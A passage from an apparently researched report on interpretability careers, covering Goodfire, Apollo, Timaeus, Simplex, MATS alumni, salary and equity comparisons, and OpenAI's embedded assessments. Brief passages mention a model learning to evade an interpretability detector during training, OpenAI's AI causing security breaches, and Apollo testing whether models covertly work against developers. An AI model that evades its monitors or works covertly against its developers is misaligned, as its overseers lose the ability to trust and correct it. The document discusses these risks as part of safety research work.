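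Other employees came straight from industry. Bissell had spent about three years at Palantir, where he was a technical lead on the healthcare team, and Deng had worked at Two Sigma, an investment firm. According to the job site startups.gallery, Goodfire has also advertised for marketing leads, a recruiter, a security architect, a machine learning engineer for life sciences and a head of platform engineering. MATS prepares people for few of these jobs. If Goodfire keeps adding customers, the share of its staff who came from MATS could fall even as their number rises.

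### From MATS to a model of DNA

Pearce's doctorate in theoretical physics was about how evolving populations and complex ecosystems change. He then joined the summer 2024 MATS cohort. According to MATS's *Michael Pearce*, he developed ways to break down a type of transformer designed to be easier to interpret. He also used meta-SAEs, which are sparse autoencoders that split the entries of another autoencoder's dictionary into smaller concepts, and used information theory to choose an autoencoder's settings. This method favors the dictionary that gives the shortest accurate description of a model's activations, counting both the dictionary and the entries used.

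At Goodfire, Pearce applies interpretability to scientific models. When the company advertised its three-month fellowship, it listed him with Balsam and Wang as the senior researchers for scientific discovery. It gave *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, published in August 2025, as an example of their work. Evo 2, a model from the research organization Arc Institute, learned from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. The project looked for evidence that Evo 2 had learned how species are related, and found those relationships reflected in the arrangement of its activations.

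The subject was close to Pearce's doctorate, and the methods resembled those he had studied at MATS. His career suggests that a short program can be most useful to someone who already knows another science well. MATS gave him a way to study models, but a three-month fellowship could not have replaced the years of earlier training that taught him about evolution.

Projects like this one require several kinds of work at Goodfire. A partner supplies the model, so somebody has to understand what the partner wants to learn. Engineers run large amounts of data through the model and store the activations. Interpretability researchers need methods that can find a structure as complicated as a family tree, and people who know the biology have to judge whether the structure is real.

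Goodfire began working in the life sciences largely by chance. Deng recalled that healthcare institutions got in touch when the company was about three months old, after hearing about it on a podcast. The institutions had trained capable models and wanted to know what the models were doing. The few people then at Goodfire had never used such models, but they found that they could apply their existing methods without having to learn much.

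A model may reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Bissell gave the example of a genomics model that relies on a person's ancestry instead of the biology a doctor cares about. It might score well on one group of patients and fail on another. Interpretability can expose the shortcut before anyone relies on the model. It can also reveal things a model has learned that scientists don't know.

Goodfire reports one discovery of this second sort, a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's. It identified them by examining a model built by Prima Mente, a startup that studies neurodegenerative disease. The model works on epigenetic data, which record chemical changes that affect how genes are used without altering the DNA sequence. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. McGrath had earlier co-written a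 paper about extracting new chess concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero and teaching them to a grandmaster. Goodfire regards that result as the first proof that the approach could work.

Leap also moved into scientific discovery, but it stopped working on language models. Goodfire still works on both, which makes it a more likely employer for alumni who want to reduce risks from general AI.

### Customers, very large models and basic research

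The clearest example of a customer deployment is at Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer. Rakuten wanted to find personal information in what its users typed so that it would not send private details to outside AI providers. Goodfire trained classifiers to detect this information from a language model's activations. These classifiers add almost no delay because they use activations from a model that is already running. Having a second language model check every message would be slower and more expensive.

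Rakuten could not let Goodfire train on real customers' data, so the team had to train on invented examples and hope the result would work on real messages. The system had to handle both English and Japanese, and the way models divide Japanese text into tokens caused a lot of bugs. Rakuten also needed to know exactly which tokens were private, because detecting that a sentence contained an address would not have been enough to remove it.

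In this case, a classifier that used the entries of a sparse autoencoder generalized best, probably because the training data was noisy. With cleaner data, Deng said, classifiers trained directly on the activations often did better. That surprised the team, because an autoencoder is supposed to separate concepts, which should make them easier to detect. The result, which came from trying to build something that worked for customers, supports Sharkey's doubts about the technique.

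Goodfire tries to choose its research based on customers' problems. Deng said that McGrath, the chief scientist, spends much of his time talking to customers, applying the best current methods to their problems and seeing where those methods fail. The company's first product used steering, which let customers adjust a model's concepts directly, but it worked less well than prompting or fine-tuning, so the researchers looked for better methods. Working with customers can correct a research agenda that has lost touch with real problems, but it can also narrow the agenda, since a customer like Rakuten doesn't need to know whether a future model will scheme.

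The company's software platform has to run these methods on much larger models than most MATS fellows use. In the interview, Bissell demonstrated steering on Kimi K2, an open Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, which he said could run on eight graphics processors. He strengthened a single autoencoder entry that the team had linked to Gen Z slang. As Kimi looked for a bug in some code, its reasoning and answers gradually filled with slang, but it kept using its tools correctly.

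Kimi K2 is about 700 times the size of the largest model Dunefsky and Chlenski trained transcoders for at MATS. At that size, even recording the activations is a serious engineering problem. Later that month, Anderson, Byun and Fross published a post on how to do it. Bissell said this difficulty is why interpretability badly needs engineers.

Goodfire also wants to use interpretability during training, whereas most methods only examine a finished model. It reports that it halved one language model's hallucinations by using interpretability to guide reinforcement learning. But if training rewards a model whenever a detector finds nothing wrong, the model may learn to evade the detector without changing the behavior. Anyone who uses this approach therefore needs a separate way to check that the behavior has changed.

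Sharkey's group does the work furthest from a product. Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq joined Goodfire after Apollo chose to focus on evaluations, and Sharkey is now a principal investigator. At Apollo, they had tested parameter decomposition only on toy models. In June 2025 Goodfire published *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, which introduced a stochastic version of the method. The group has since developed an adversarial version.

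According to MATS, the group has used these methods to trace circuits, to find computations spread across several of a transformer's attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens), and to deal with feature splitting. Feature splitting happens when a sparse autoencoder breaks one concept into several narrower entries, so the number of concepts a researcher finds depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. This is progress for a project that might have stalled when Apollo's team broke up.

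Sharkey still thinks something important is missing. His team looks for the shortest description of what a network does, but is not sure it is using the right kind of description. A list of separate components may be a clumsy way to describe a smooth shape. For instance, if a model arranges the days of the week around a ring, describing the ring is shorter than listing each day as an unrelated entry. Sharkey suspects that such shapes, called manifolds, are part of the answer, and he wants his MATS fellows' projects to draw on the idea.

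### OpenAI's approach and an agreement to work inside it

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, and OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That price would have been at least four times Goodfire's February valuation.

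Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had been a researcher at OpenAI before joining Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Program alumni may have helped make Goodfire attractive to OpenAI, but Cammarata is the only researcher the reports single out.

The talks ended without a sale. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. As an independent company, Goodfire can work with several AI companies and keep its scientific partners. Its owners may also have expected the company to be worth more later, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

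On November 16, 2026, the same day as the news of the talks, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo, METR and Transluce as the four organizations that would study its models from inside the company. Depending on the assessment, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible.

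Goodfire is placing interpretability researchers at OpenAI, where they will use its platform to monitor training runs and diagnose problems. These researchers will be able to study a leading model during training, and the lack of such access is one of the main disadvantages of working at a new organization. OpenAI has not said who they are, so it is unclear whether any of them came through a training program.

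The arrangement is less independent than the word "assessment" suggests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work, but was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. Apollo has a more conventional evaluator's role. It will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot ask it to remove a finding just for being unfavorable.

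Goodfire also has unusual ties to the companies involved. OpenAI had recently considered buying it, and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, is an investor. OpenAI's rules for its assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should help, but Goodfire's published findings about OpenAI will be more convincing if researchers with no stake in either company can check them.

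## Pay and the choice between a new organization and a frontier lab

Of the six new organizations, Goodfire competes most directly with the frontier labs for staff. It hires interpretability researchers in San Francisco and gives them equity (shares or share options). Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* role is very similar and is in the same city. In January 2026, Anthropic advertised a base salary of $315,000 to $560,000 for it, while Goodfire's range was $200,000 to $400,000. Anthropic has since raised its range, and Goodfire has not.

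Few other employers advertise such a close match. OpenAI's *Researcher* is an interpretability job, but Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) is for engineers and covers several kinds of safety work. The latest available pay range for an interpretability scientist at Google DeepMind dates from March 2025. Apollo Research no longer hires for interpretability, so its nearest equivalent is *Research Scientist (Control)*, a job on monitoring AI agents. Simplex's researchers work for the Astera Institute, which advertised an ordinary research post and a *Senior Research Scientist* post. Timaeus was recruiting in April 2026, shortly before it became part of Resolution.

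| Employer | Job | Date | Place | Advertised annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Interpretability scientist | January 2026 | San Francisco | $315,000–$560,000 |
| Anthropic | Interpretability scientist | June 2026 | San Francisco | $350,000–$850,000 |
| OpenAI | Interpretability researcher | October 2026 | San Francisco | $380,000–$500,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Interpretability scientist | March 2025 | United States | $136,000–$300,000 |
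| Google DeepMind | Safety research engineer | August 2026 | California or New York | $174,000–$253,000 |
| Goodfire | Research scientist | November 2026 | San Francisco | $200,000–$400,000 |
| Goodfire | Research scientist | November 2026 | London | £150,000–£300,000 |
| Apollo | Control scientist | September 2026 | San Francisco | $204,000–$385,000 |
| Apollo | Control scientist | September 2026 | London | £136,000–£258,000 |
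| Astera (Simplex) | Research scientist | June 2026 | Emeryville, California | $140,000–$200,000 |
| Astera (Simplex) | Senior research scientist | April 2026 | Emeryville, California | $180,000–$400,000 |
| Timaeus | Scientist or engineer | April 2026 | Remote, with three hubs | $80,000–$200,000 |

No comparable figures are available for Leap or Decode. Independent researchers have no advertised range because each applicant asks a funder for a specific amount. Bloom's first grant was $50,000. MATS's new extension stipend of $7,680 a month would come to about $92,000 over a full year, so a fellow who moved from an extension to the bottom of Goodfire's range would more than double their income.

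### How far apart are Anthropic and Goodfire?

On the January figures, Anthropic's and Goodfire's pay ranges overlapped from $315,000 to $400,000. Anthropic's midpoint was $437,500, and Goodfire's was $300,000, which is $137,500 (31%) lower. By June the overlap had shrunk to between $350,000 and $400,000, and Anthropic's midpoint had risen to $600,000, twice Goodfire's. Anthropic was still advertising the same range in late July.

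Anthropic called the range "base compensation" in January and "annual compensation" in June, so the later figures might include something besides base salary. That probably does not explain the increase, because Anthropic's June advertisement for *Research Engineer, Interpretability* used the new wording but kept the old range of $315,000 to $560,000. OpenAI's range has also risen, from $310,000–$460,000 in a December 2025 advertisement for the same kind of job (OpenAI).

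Goodfire kept the same advertised pay range after raising $150 million in February 2026. An advertisement from when it had raised only $57 million offers $200,000 to $400,000, the same as the November version. Goodfire may still have started offering higher pay within that range or more equity, since neither change would appear in an advertisement.

A midpoint is halfway between the lowest and highest salary on offer, so it is a poor guide to what most employees earn. Suppose Anthropic hired nine people at $360,000 and one at $800,000. Their average would be $404,000, far below the midpoint of $600,000. In an earlier advertisement for engineers, Anthropic said that pay within the range depended on job-related factors, such as a person's place on its internal career ladder. OpenAI likewise says that base pay varies with individual circumstances. A recent MATS fellow is more likely to start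 near the bottom of a range than in the middle. For that fellow, the difference between the two companies would be about $150,000 on the June figures.

Seniority can affect pay as much as the choice of employer does. Simplex's ordinary research scientists can earn up to $200,000, which is 57% of Anthropic's June minimum, but its senior scientists can earn up to $400,000. A senior person at Simplex could therefore earn more than a junior one at Anthropic.

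Pay also varies somewhat by city. In October 2025 Apollo converted its London salaries at about $1.35 to the pound. At that rate, Goodfire's advertised London range is worth about $202,000 to $405,000, almost the same as its San Francisco range. Apollo's London range is worth about 10% less than its San Francisco one.

Only some frontier labs pay more than new organizations. Google DeepMind's engineer would earn $174,000 to $253,000 plus a target bonus of 15%, for a total of $200,000 to $291,000. Goodfire's base salary starts at the same point and goes more than $100,000 higher. Engineers and scientists may be on different scales, but Google DeepMind's 2025 range for interpretability scientists also stopped at $300,000 before bonus and equity. On these figures, only Anthropic and OpenAI clearly pay higher base salaries than Goodfire.

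Working conditions also differ, and some people would weigh them against pay. Goodfire's San Francisco staff work in the office five days a week, except during one company-wide remote week each month. Anthropic expects most staff to be in the office at least a quarter of the time. Timaeus let people work remotely and paid extra to those who worked at its hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne or London.

### What Goodfire's equity would have to earn

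Equity could make up for a lower salary, but how much it must earn depends on the size of the grant, and Goodfire does not publish that. So suppose, purely as an example, that a new employee receives options on 0.1% of the company. An option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, so it pays off only if the shares become worth more than that price. Let V₀ be the company's value at the option price and V its later value. To make up four years of the January gap in midpoints, ignoring taxes and dilution, the options must satisfy

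0.001 × (V − V₀) = 4 × $137,500 = $550,000

The company's value would therefore have to rise by $550 million. If the option price matched Goodfire's February 2026 valuation of $1.25 billion, the company would have to reach $1.8 billion. With the June figures, the four-year gap is $1.2 million, and the company would have to reach $2.45 billion.

Dilution makes breaking even harder, because each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company when it sells new shares to investors. Suppose later funding rounds cut the employee's 0.1% to 0.08%. Buying the shares would still cost $1.25 million, so on the January figures they would still have to be worth $1.8 million for the employee to break even. The company would then have to be worth $2.25 billion instead of $1.8 billion.

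The Information reported that OpenAI was interested in buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. At $5 billion, and without dilution, the invented grant would have earned $3.75 million, nearly seven times the January gap over four years. But there was no sale, and a higher valuation alone gives employees no cash. If Goodfire's value fell below the option price and stayed there, the options would be worth nothing.

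Frontier labs grant equity too, so the salary gap is only part of what someone gives up by choosing Goodfire. If Anthropic's offer also included shares worth $200,000 a year (also an invented figure), the total gap on the January salaries would grow to $1.35 million over four years. Goodfire's value would then have to rise by $1.35 billion to close that gap. Neither Anthropic nor Goodfire publishes the size of its grants, so outsiders can't tell which package is worth more.

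Equity in a large lab may also be easier to sell. Simplify, the job site that lists OpenAI's interpretability job, reports that OpenAI staff sold $7 billion of shares in August 2026 and $6.6 billion the previous October. Google grants equity in its publicly traded parent company, Alphabet, although it warns applicants that these grants are discretionary. Goodfire is much smaller, so it has more room to multiply in value but is also more likely to fail. An employee whose salary and savings both depend on one young company takes more risk than an investor who owns shares in fifty companies.

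Some people in AI safety plan to give away much of their equity. Anthropic has offered to match employees' donations of equity, and in the earlier engineering advertisement it promised UK staff a three-to-one match on up to half of their equity grant. That could be a reason for someone who wants to fund safety research to choose Anthropic, even if they wouldn't spend the extra pay on themselves.

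### Pay at Apollo and Timaeus

In December 2024 Apollo Research told donors that it wanted to hire more people and "pay less uncompetitive salaries to attract and retain talent". But it was still getting the candidates it most wanted, and its applicants were becoming more senior, so low pay had not stopped it from hiring well, at least among people willing to apply. Its update to donors does not link anyone's departure to pay.

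Earlier that year, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, had called Apollo's wages "pretty good" in the online discussion of MATS's winter review. He was explaining why AI policy jobs might be less attractive than lab jobs, and mentioned Apollo and METR as outside organizations that could compete. The two opinions are compatible if Apollo paid well compared with nonprofits and governments but poorly compared with Anthropic.

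Apollo's advertised pay has since risen. In October 2025 it offered £100,000 to £200,000 for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*. Eleven months later it offered £136,000 to £258,000 for the control job in London, 36% more at the bottom of the range and 29% more at the top. These are different jobs, and a job researching scheming was still listed at the old range in August 2026, so the increase for any particular employee may have been smaller. Apollo had also become a company by then, which let it offer equity. In San Francisco it now advertises almost the same base salaries as Goodfire.

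Apollo Research evidently still considered its pay too low. In its *AI Security Researcher* listing, which was still online in November 2026, it wrote that it expected to "meaningfully raise salaries soon". Higher pay would not help someone who wants to do interpretability research there, because the *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* listing, which still showed the old pay range, included a note that the company was not hiring for interpretability roles.

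Timaeus remained much cheaper to run. Its top salary rose from $140,000 in early 2025 to $160,000 in January 2026. The $200,000 it advertised that spring was the same $160,000 plus a 25% bonus for working at a hub. Its January advertisement also offered contractors $50 to $100 an hour (Timaeus), or $104,000 to $208,000 over a standard full-time year of 2,080 hours. The higher figures include a premium of about 30% because contractors receive no benefits.

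Even so, Timaeus grew from eight people in February 2025 to about 20 in spring 2026. Many of the mathematicians and physicists it wanted to hire may have compared its salaries with a university's rather than Anthropic's. Some lived in Melbourne, where there were few frontier lab jobs, or preferred to work remotely. Advertised pay doesn't show how much these reasons mattered compared with an interest in singular learning theory.

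### The 2024 argument over frontier labs

The online discussion in which Kidd praised Apollo's pay began when a reader who worked in AI policy asked about fellows' ambitions. The reader found it striking that the fellows' three favorite employers were all frontier labs, and suspected that most fellows would do more good at a government institute, at METR or in a new organization. Kidd and Nanda replied and largely agreed with each other.

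Kidd mainly explained the fellows' preferences. He said that interpretability was the largest research area in that cohort, that some of the field's leading teams were at the labs, and that more people in AI safety had come to believe most useful alignment research would happen at the labs, especially once AI could assist with it. He also mentioned how hard it was to fund a new organization. He cautioned that the survey answers were weak evidence of how many fellows wanted to found an organization, because MATS had asked which employers should attend a career fair.

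The reader replied that studying interpretability may lead some fellows to want lab jobs, while others may choose the subject because they already want those jobs. MATS also chooses its mentors and fellows, so it helps create the preferences it reports. The reader doubted that the labs needed MATS's help as much as governments did, since the labs were already popular and could pay for the best technical people.

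Nanda defended the labs more directly. Besides the points about model access and engineering, he argued that whoever builds the most powerful AI should have an excellent safety team. He also thought a lab would usually have more skilled colleagues to learn from. He defended only safety teams, and agreed that it would be bad if fellows were joining teams that make models more powerful. Outside the labs, he named Apollo and various academic groups as the main places to do interpretability.

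They also discussed whether money was drawing people to the labs. Kidd thought it plausible that some fellows were partly motivated by money or status. But he pointed out that mentors had rated the median fellow 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk, and had given 85% of fellows at least a 6. A score of 5 meant a fellow might change focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient.

Another participant objected that many of those mentors worked at labs and might not notice the problem. Kidd then found that 63% of the fellows who scored 5 or lower had a lab mentor, compared with 27% of those who scored higher. He thought lab mentors might judge more strictly or attract less committed fellows, and that both were probably true. The objector thought the second explanation was much more likely.

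These figures are about the closest public evidence on whether pay or prestige attracts fellows to labs. But they record mentors' opinions during the program, and nobody has matched them with the jobs fellows later took. A fellow with a low score might have joined a nonprofit, and one with a high score might have chosen Anthropic for its research.

### How those arguments look in 2026

Later evidence supports Nanda's point about access. In August 2026, while recruiting an engineer to build secure tools for its researchers, Anthropic wrote that interpretability requires "deep access to frontier models". Anthropic has a reason to emphasize what it can offer, but outsiders have described the same problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's new research on neurons but regretted that nobody outside the labs could tell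 whether the methods worked on the labs' private models. The blogger still expected at least some of the work to transfer.

Goodfire has an agreement to place researchers inside OpenAI, so a job at a new organization can now lead to the kind of access Nanda had in mind, at least for the few people Goodfire sends. Unlike lab employees, they depend on the agreement for that access. Outsiders can also study open models, such as Kimi K2, that are much larger than those available in 2024.

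A new organization can have one advantage in access, because it can work with several labs at once. In its advertisement for researchers to study scheming, Apollo promised "a breadth of models that no single AI lab could offer". This breadth is valuable for comparing how models behave, but less useful for interpretability unless the labs also let outsiders examine the models' internal computations. For most agreements, no details about such access are public.

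The argument that labs are better places to learn engineering has also gained some support. Anthropic said in its June 2026 advertisement for engineers that engineering and infrastructure had become a bottleneck in its interpretability research. It was applying the research to safety audits of frontier models, which had deadlines. By May 2025, Google DeepMind had formed a team to use models' internal computations to make them safer in production. A newcomer who gets such a job can learn to run experiments at a scale that few small organizations can afford.

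Goodfire's work on very large models offers similar training, however, so size alone does not decide the choice. AI has also changed which skills researchers need most. In spring 2026 Timaeus said that AI assistants already did calculations, ran experiments and wrote code for its team, and that checking their work was now the harder part. If that is true elsewhere, a newcomer may benefit more from colleagues who can tell when a result is wrong than from ones who write excellent code. Both labs and new organizations have such people.

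A new organization is not necessarily easier to join, either. Goodfire asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, and one version of its advertisement asked for at least two years of relevant work. OpenAI asked for at least two years of research engineering, and Google DeepMind's engineering job required three years of software or machine learning experience. Anthropic wanted a strong scientific record in any field and some interpretability work, and the years of experience it required depended on the level of the job. A fellow straight out of MATS might struggle to meet any of these requirements.

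Kidd said MATS let senior lab researchers work with potential recruits for up to six and a half months before hiring them. Sharkey, Bushnaq, Riechers and Shai, who lead new organizations, now have the same opportunity because they supervise MATS fellows.

Independence is harder to judge, because each employer limits its researchers differently. Google DeepMind's advertisement for interpretability scientists described understanding models "with practicality as a focus", so someone who wanted to spend years on a new theory might not fit in. Anthropic still presented its long-term goal as understanding how networks work in general. Goodfire has to satisfy customers and investors, while Simplex depends on Astera. A researcher's freedom may depend more on the team's leader and funder than on whether the employer is a frontier lab.

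Apollo, the one new organization on Nanda's 2024 list, has since left interpretability. Goodfire and Simplex were just starting when he wrote. Someone giving the same advice today could name more places outside the labs, but an employee who chose Apollo for its interpretability research would have had to move within about a year to continue it.

Of the conditions Kidd described, funding has changed the most. Resolution and Goodfire have each raised hundreds of times the $300,000 that the reader suggested for starting a small organization. That $300,000, spread over three people and nine months, is about $133,000 per person per year, including compute, so any founder who raised it would have paid far less than Anthropic. The large sums went to organizations with established leaders, and they do not show that a recent fellow would find it easier to raise a first $300,000 today.

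### Who moved, and what they said about it

The table lists people from the previous sections who left one of the new organizations or joined one from a frontier lab. Most never explained their decision publicly.

| Person | Training program | Move | Reason given publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stefan Heimersheim | MATS | Apollo to FAR.AI, then Google DeepMind | None found |
| Joseph Bloom | ARENA and MATS | Decode to UK AI Security Institute | None found for the move itself |
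| Lucius Bushnaq | AI Safety Camp | Apollo to Goodfire | Sharkey spoke for the team |
| Lee Sharkey | None listed | Apollo to Goodfire | Apollo's focus on evaluations, and his ties to Goodfire's founders |
| Dan Braun | None listed | Apollo to Goodfire | Sharkey spoke for the team |
| Jake Mendel | None listed | Apollo to Open Philanthropy | None found |
| Tom McGrath | None listed | Google DeepMind to Goodfire | Wanted to make interpretability useful |
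| Nick Cammarata | None listed | OpenAI to Goodfire | None found |

Heimersheim is the only program alumnus on record as moving from one of the six organizations to a frontier lab, Google DeepMind. He may have moved for the pay, the models, the colleagues or the city. He didn't mention money, and even if he had, his move would be a weak example of lab pay attracting people, because Google DeepMind advertises lower salaries than Anthropic and OpenAI.

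Sharkey discussed money only as a way to pay for compute and did not mention his own salary. Bloom later praised the UK AI Security Institute's limits on conflicts of interest. If those limits influenced his decision to leave Decode, they would be a reason to avoid equity in an AI company, whatever it was worth.

McGrath and Cammarata moved in the opposite direction, out of frontier labs, but both were established in the field and could choose among employers more freely than a new fellow. McGrath also co-founded Goodfire, so he probably received much more equity than an ordinary employee.

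Program alumni who founded organizations have mostly stayed with them. Of Hobbhahn, Rumbelow, Riechers, Shai, Hoogland and Bloom, only Bloom is known to have left, if Hoogland's move to Resolution with Timaeus counts as staying. Retention over about three years is therefore high, but partly because a founder whose project ran out of money after six months would be much harder to find. Founders also control their own research and may own a large share of the company, which gives them reasons to stay that their employees lack.

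No comparable record exists for employees. Goodfire, Simplex and Apollo do not publish how many researchers have left or where they went, and the labs do not report how many recruits came from new organizations. A few resignations are visible because the researchers were prominent or updated a biography, but others may have gone unnoticed.

Many alumni never face a choice between Goodfire and Anthropic. MATS's 2024 follow-up found no clear case of a fellow getting the lab job they had planned on, so those who went on to independent research or a PhD may have had no higher-paying lab offer to turn down.

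## How the new employers recruit and what they changed about careers

Five of the six new organizations had a founder who had attended a training program, but few of their early employees are known to have attended one. The founders mostly hired people they already knew or people with years of experience elsewhere, and several later advertised more widely. The table compares their hiring methods and adds Transluce, an AI research nonprofit that academics founded in 2024.

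| Organization | Founders' background | First recruits | Later recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | One from MATS | Former colleagues, two of them from Conjecture | Open calls from August 2023 |
| Timaeus | One from MATS | The founders' collaborators | Hiring round in autumn 2023, then open calls |
| Simplex | MATS and PIBBSS | Not established | Hackathon, then open calls through Astera |
| Leap | One from MATS | Experienced engineers and a co-founder from business | Not established |
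| Decode | One from ARENA and MATS | None on record besides the founders | Neuronpedia fellowship in 2025 |
| Goodfire | Industry and Google DeepMind | Mostly people from industry | Paid fellowships and open calls |
| Transluce | Universities | Not established | Open calls |

A team of four or eight cannot easily support someone who needs constant help, so it made sense for founders to start by hiring people whose work they had seen. But this limited them to people they happened to have met.

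Goodfire's fellowships let it see how candidates work for one to three months before hiring them. Frontier labs use this method too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of early results from its interpretability team, includes research on sparse autoencoders from the company's fellows program.

Astera advertised for a research scientist at Simplex with an unusual combination of skills, someone who can do rigorous mathematics and work directly with real models and data. One of Simplex's near-term goals is a method for finding the belief patterns in a real language model when researchers don't know beforehand what they look like. In the original experiment, the researchers had calculated the correct pattern first. A three-month program can teach a mathematician to run experiments on a transformer, but it can't teach the mathematics.

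### Transluce and its academic founders

Transluce is a nonprofit run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, who came from MIT. According to its *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* advertisement, it builds AI-driven tools for understanding and debugging other AI systems, and wants these tools to set industry standards for evaluation. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Transluce's work was adjacent to interpretability.

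Academic founders can recruit without a training program because a professor may have watched a graduate student work for five years, while a MATS mentor usually has 12 weeks. It is unclear how many of Transluce's staff were recruited from universities this way, but a university research group could not easily supply all the engineers Transluce now wants. Transluce planned to expand its engineering staff from 20 to more than 40, according to its *Vice President of Engineering* advertisement. Those 20 engineers equal nearly half of Goodfire's total staff in February 2026.

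For its general research job, Transluce wants original ideas, strong programming and deep knowledge of one area of machine learning. Interpretability is only one of the areas it suggests. The advertised salary of $250,000 to $500,000 is higher than Goodfire's, although Transluce, as a nonprofit, cannot offer shares. Another job at the same salary is for researchers who know about mental health, child safety or a related social science and can help test how chatbots treat vulnerable users. They need enough technical skill to adapt simulated users and improve an AI grader's instructions, but they do not have to be machine learning engineers, so a psychologist who has never examined a model's activations could apply.

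### What employers told MATS

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They worked at labs, companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies, which MATS chose to cover the AI safety field. John Teichman conducted every interview and wrote up his impressions, so the results show what employers worry about but not how common each worry is.

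Employers mainly lacked senior people who could supervise others, so they had more promising junior candidates than they could train, even when they had the money to hire them. They therefore looked for people who could work almost unsupervised from the start. In judging candidates, they relied most on having worked with them or on a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they knew. Degrees, interviews and even publications counted for less. Internal limits on headcount instead stopped some larger organizations from growing when they had room for more people.

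Employers found research taste the most important skill and the hardest to teach. It is the ability to choose a promising question, keep the project to a sensible size and decide what to do next without constant guidance. Employers also wanted more training in machine learning and better software habits, such as knowing when quick, disposable code is good enough and when colleagues will have to maintain it. Many candidates also struggled to navigate a large existing codebase or coordinate with other teams. Candidates for policy jobs mainly lacked practical knowledge of how governments work.

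Employers expected AI to raise these requirements. Senior engineers got more out of AI coding tools because they could recognize badly designed code, which junior engineers often accepted and left for others to rewrite. Most demand was still for researchers who could run experiments quickly within an existing agenda, but most of the technical organizations expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years. A reader asked whether the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up and was told that MATS had not formally checked, though its categories of researcher still seemed to fit.

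The interviews led to six recommendations:

- Assess candidates over longer periods, because three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.
- Run four-week work trials purely for hiring.
- Have mentors write evaluations in a standard form, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence.
- Let fellows practice on large shared codebases.
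- Place people interested in policy directly in government offices, think tanks or similar bodies.
- Teach researchers more about the whole field, including forecasting and the economics of computing power.

MATS acknowledges the tension between longer assessments and four-week trials. Some employers thought the trials would let them screen four to five times as many people but would eliminate most of the research. Only three such trials fit into a 12-week fellowship, so these employers were presumably assuming larger groups as well.

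The findings about supervision, references and research taste concern technical safety teams in general, and the policy findings come from fewer interviews. None is specific to interpretability employers. MATS does not name the organizations, so it is unclear whether Goodfire or Simplex took part. MATS also has an interest in concluding that fellowships are important for hiring. Still, the shortage of supervisors matches what Timaeus and Resolution have said.

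### Permanent jobs outside the labs

There are more salaried interpretability jobs outside the frontier labs than in 2023, when the grantmaker who assessed Bloom expected none of the likely employers to hire him. In 2024, Nanda suggested Apollo and some academic groups as places to work outside the labs. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours in mid-2025, his suggestions included Goodfire, Transluce, and university groups at Northeastern and Harvard. He was still baffled that an interpretability startup without a product could raise $50 million.

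Apollo and Timaeus began in 2023 with 12 people between them. Goodfire alone later grew to more than 40. Many of these people build software or do work other than interpretability research, so the number of research jobs grew by less than the total headcount.

The labs and Conjecture, where Sharkey and Braun worked, had offered permanent interpretability jobs before any of these organizations existed, so the new organizations added employers to an existing kind of career. Jobs at the new organizations last only as long as the employer's plans do. Apollo's interpretability team broke up after about two years, and Leap moved into scientific data. Unlike grant recipients, who know when their funding ends, employees at a young organization may learn of a change in strategy only after it happens.

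### Engineers and researchers who work with customers

Engineering jobs in interpretability also existed earlier, and Braun had one at Conjecture. The change came later, when researchers at Goodfire and Leap had to satisfy customers outside the field. Apollo's first interpretability team and Timaeus had no such customers.

Labs had partly made this change too. Google DeepMind had a team working on interpretability for its production models by May 2025, about when Goodfire was beginning to grow. But outsiders find it hard to get this kind of job at a lab. MATS Research found that frontier companies separate safety research from the work of building its results into products. That work requires senior engineers who can reduce one kind of harmful output without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Companies usually fill these jobs with engineers they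 already employ.

MATS concluded from its interviews that nobody can study this production work outside a frontier lab. Goodfire built privacy classifiers for Rakuten, which suggests that people can learn at least some of it elsewhere. But the classifiers did not change how Rakuten's model behaved, so Goodfire's engineers did not face the harder problem of improving one behavior without damaging others. Working at a new organization may be a good way to learn to deploy interpretability tools, but it can't yet replace experience training a frontier model.

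### Alumni who choose the next fellows

Riechers went from MATS fellow to MATS mentor and now leads a stream with Shai, his co-founder at Simplex. Conmy, a MATS alumnus at Google DeepMind, also became a mentor and runs his own stream. Lab researchers were already mentoring at MATS before Simplex existed. Sharkey and Bushnaq mentor there for Goodfire, though neither is on record as a MATS alumnus.

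The new organizations give fellows a chance to work with a possible employer outside the labs. That chance matters more if employers trust direct experience most, as they told MATS. Pearce, who was Sharkey's fellow before both joined Goodfire, may be an example.

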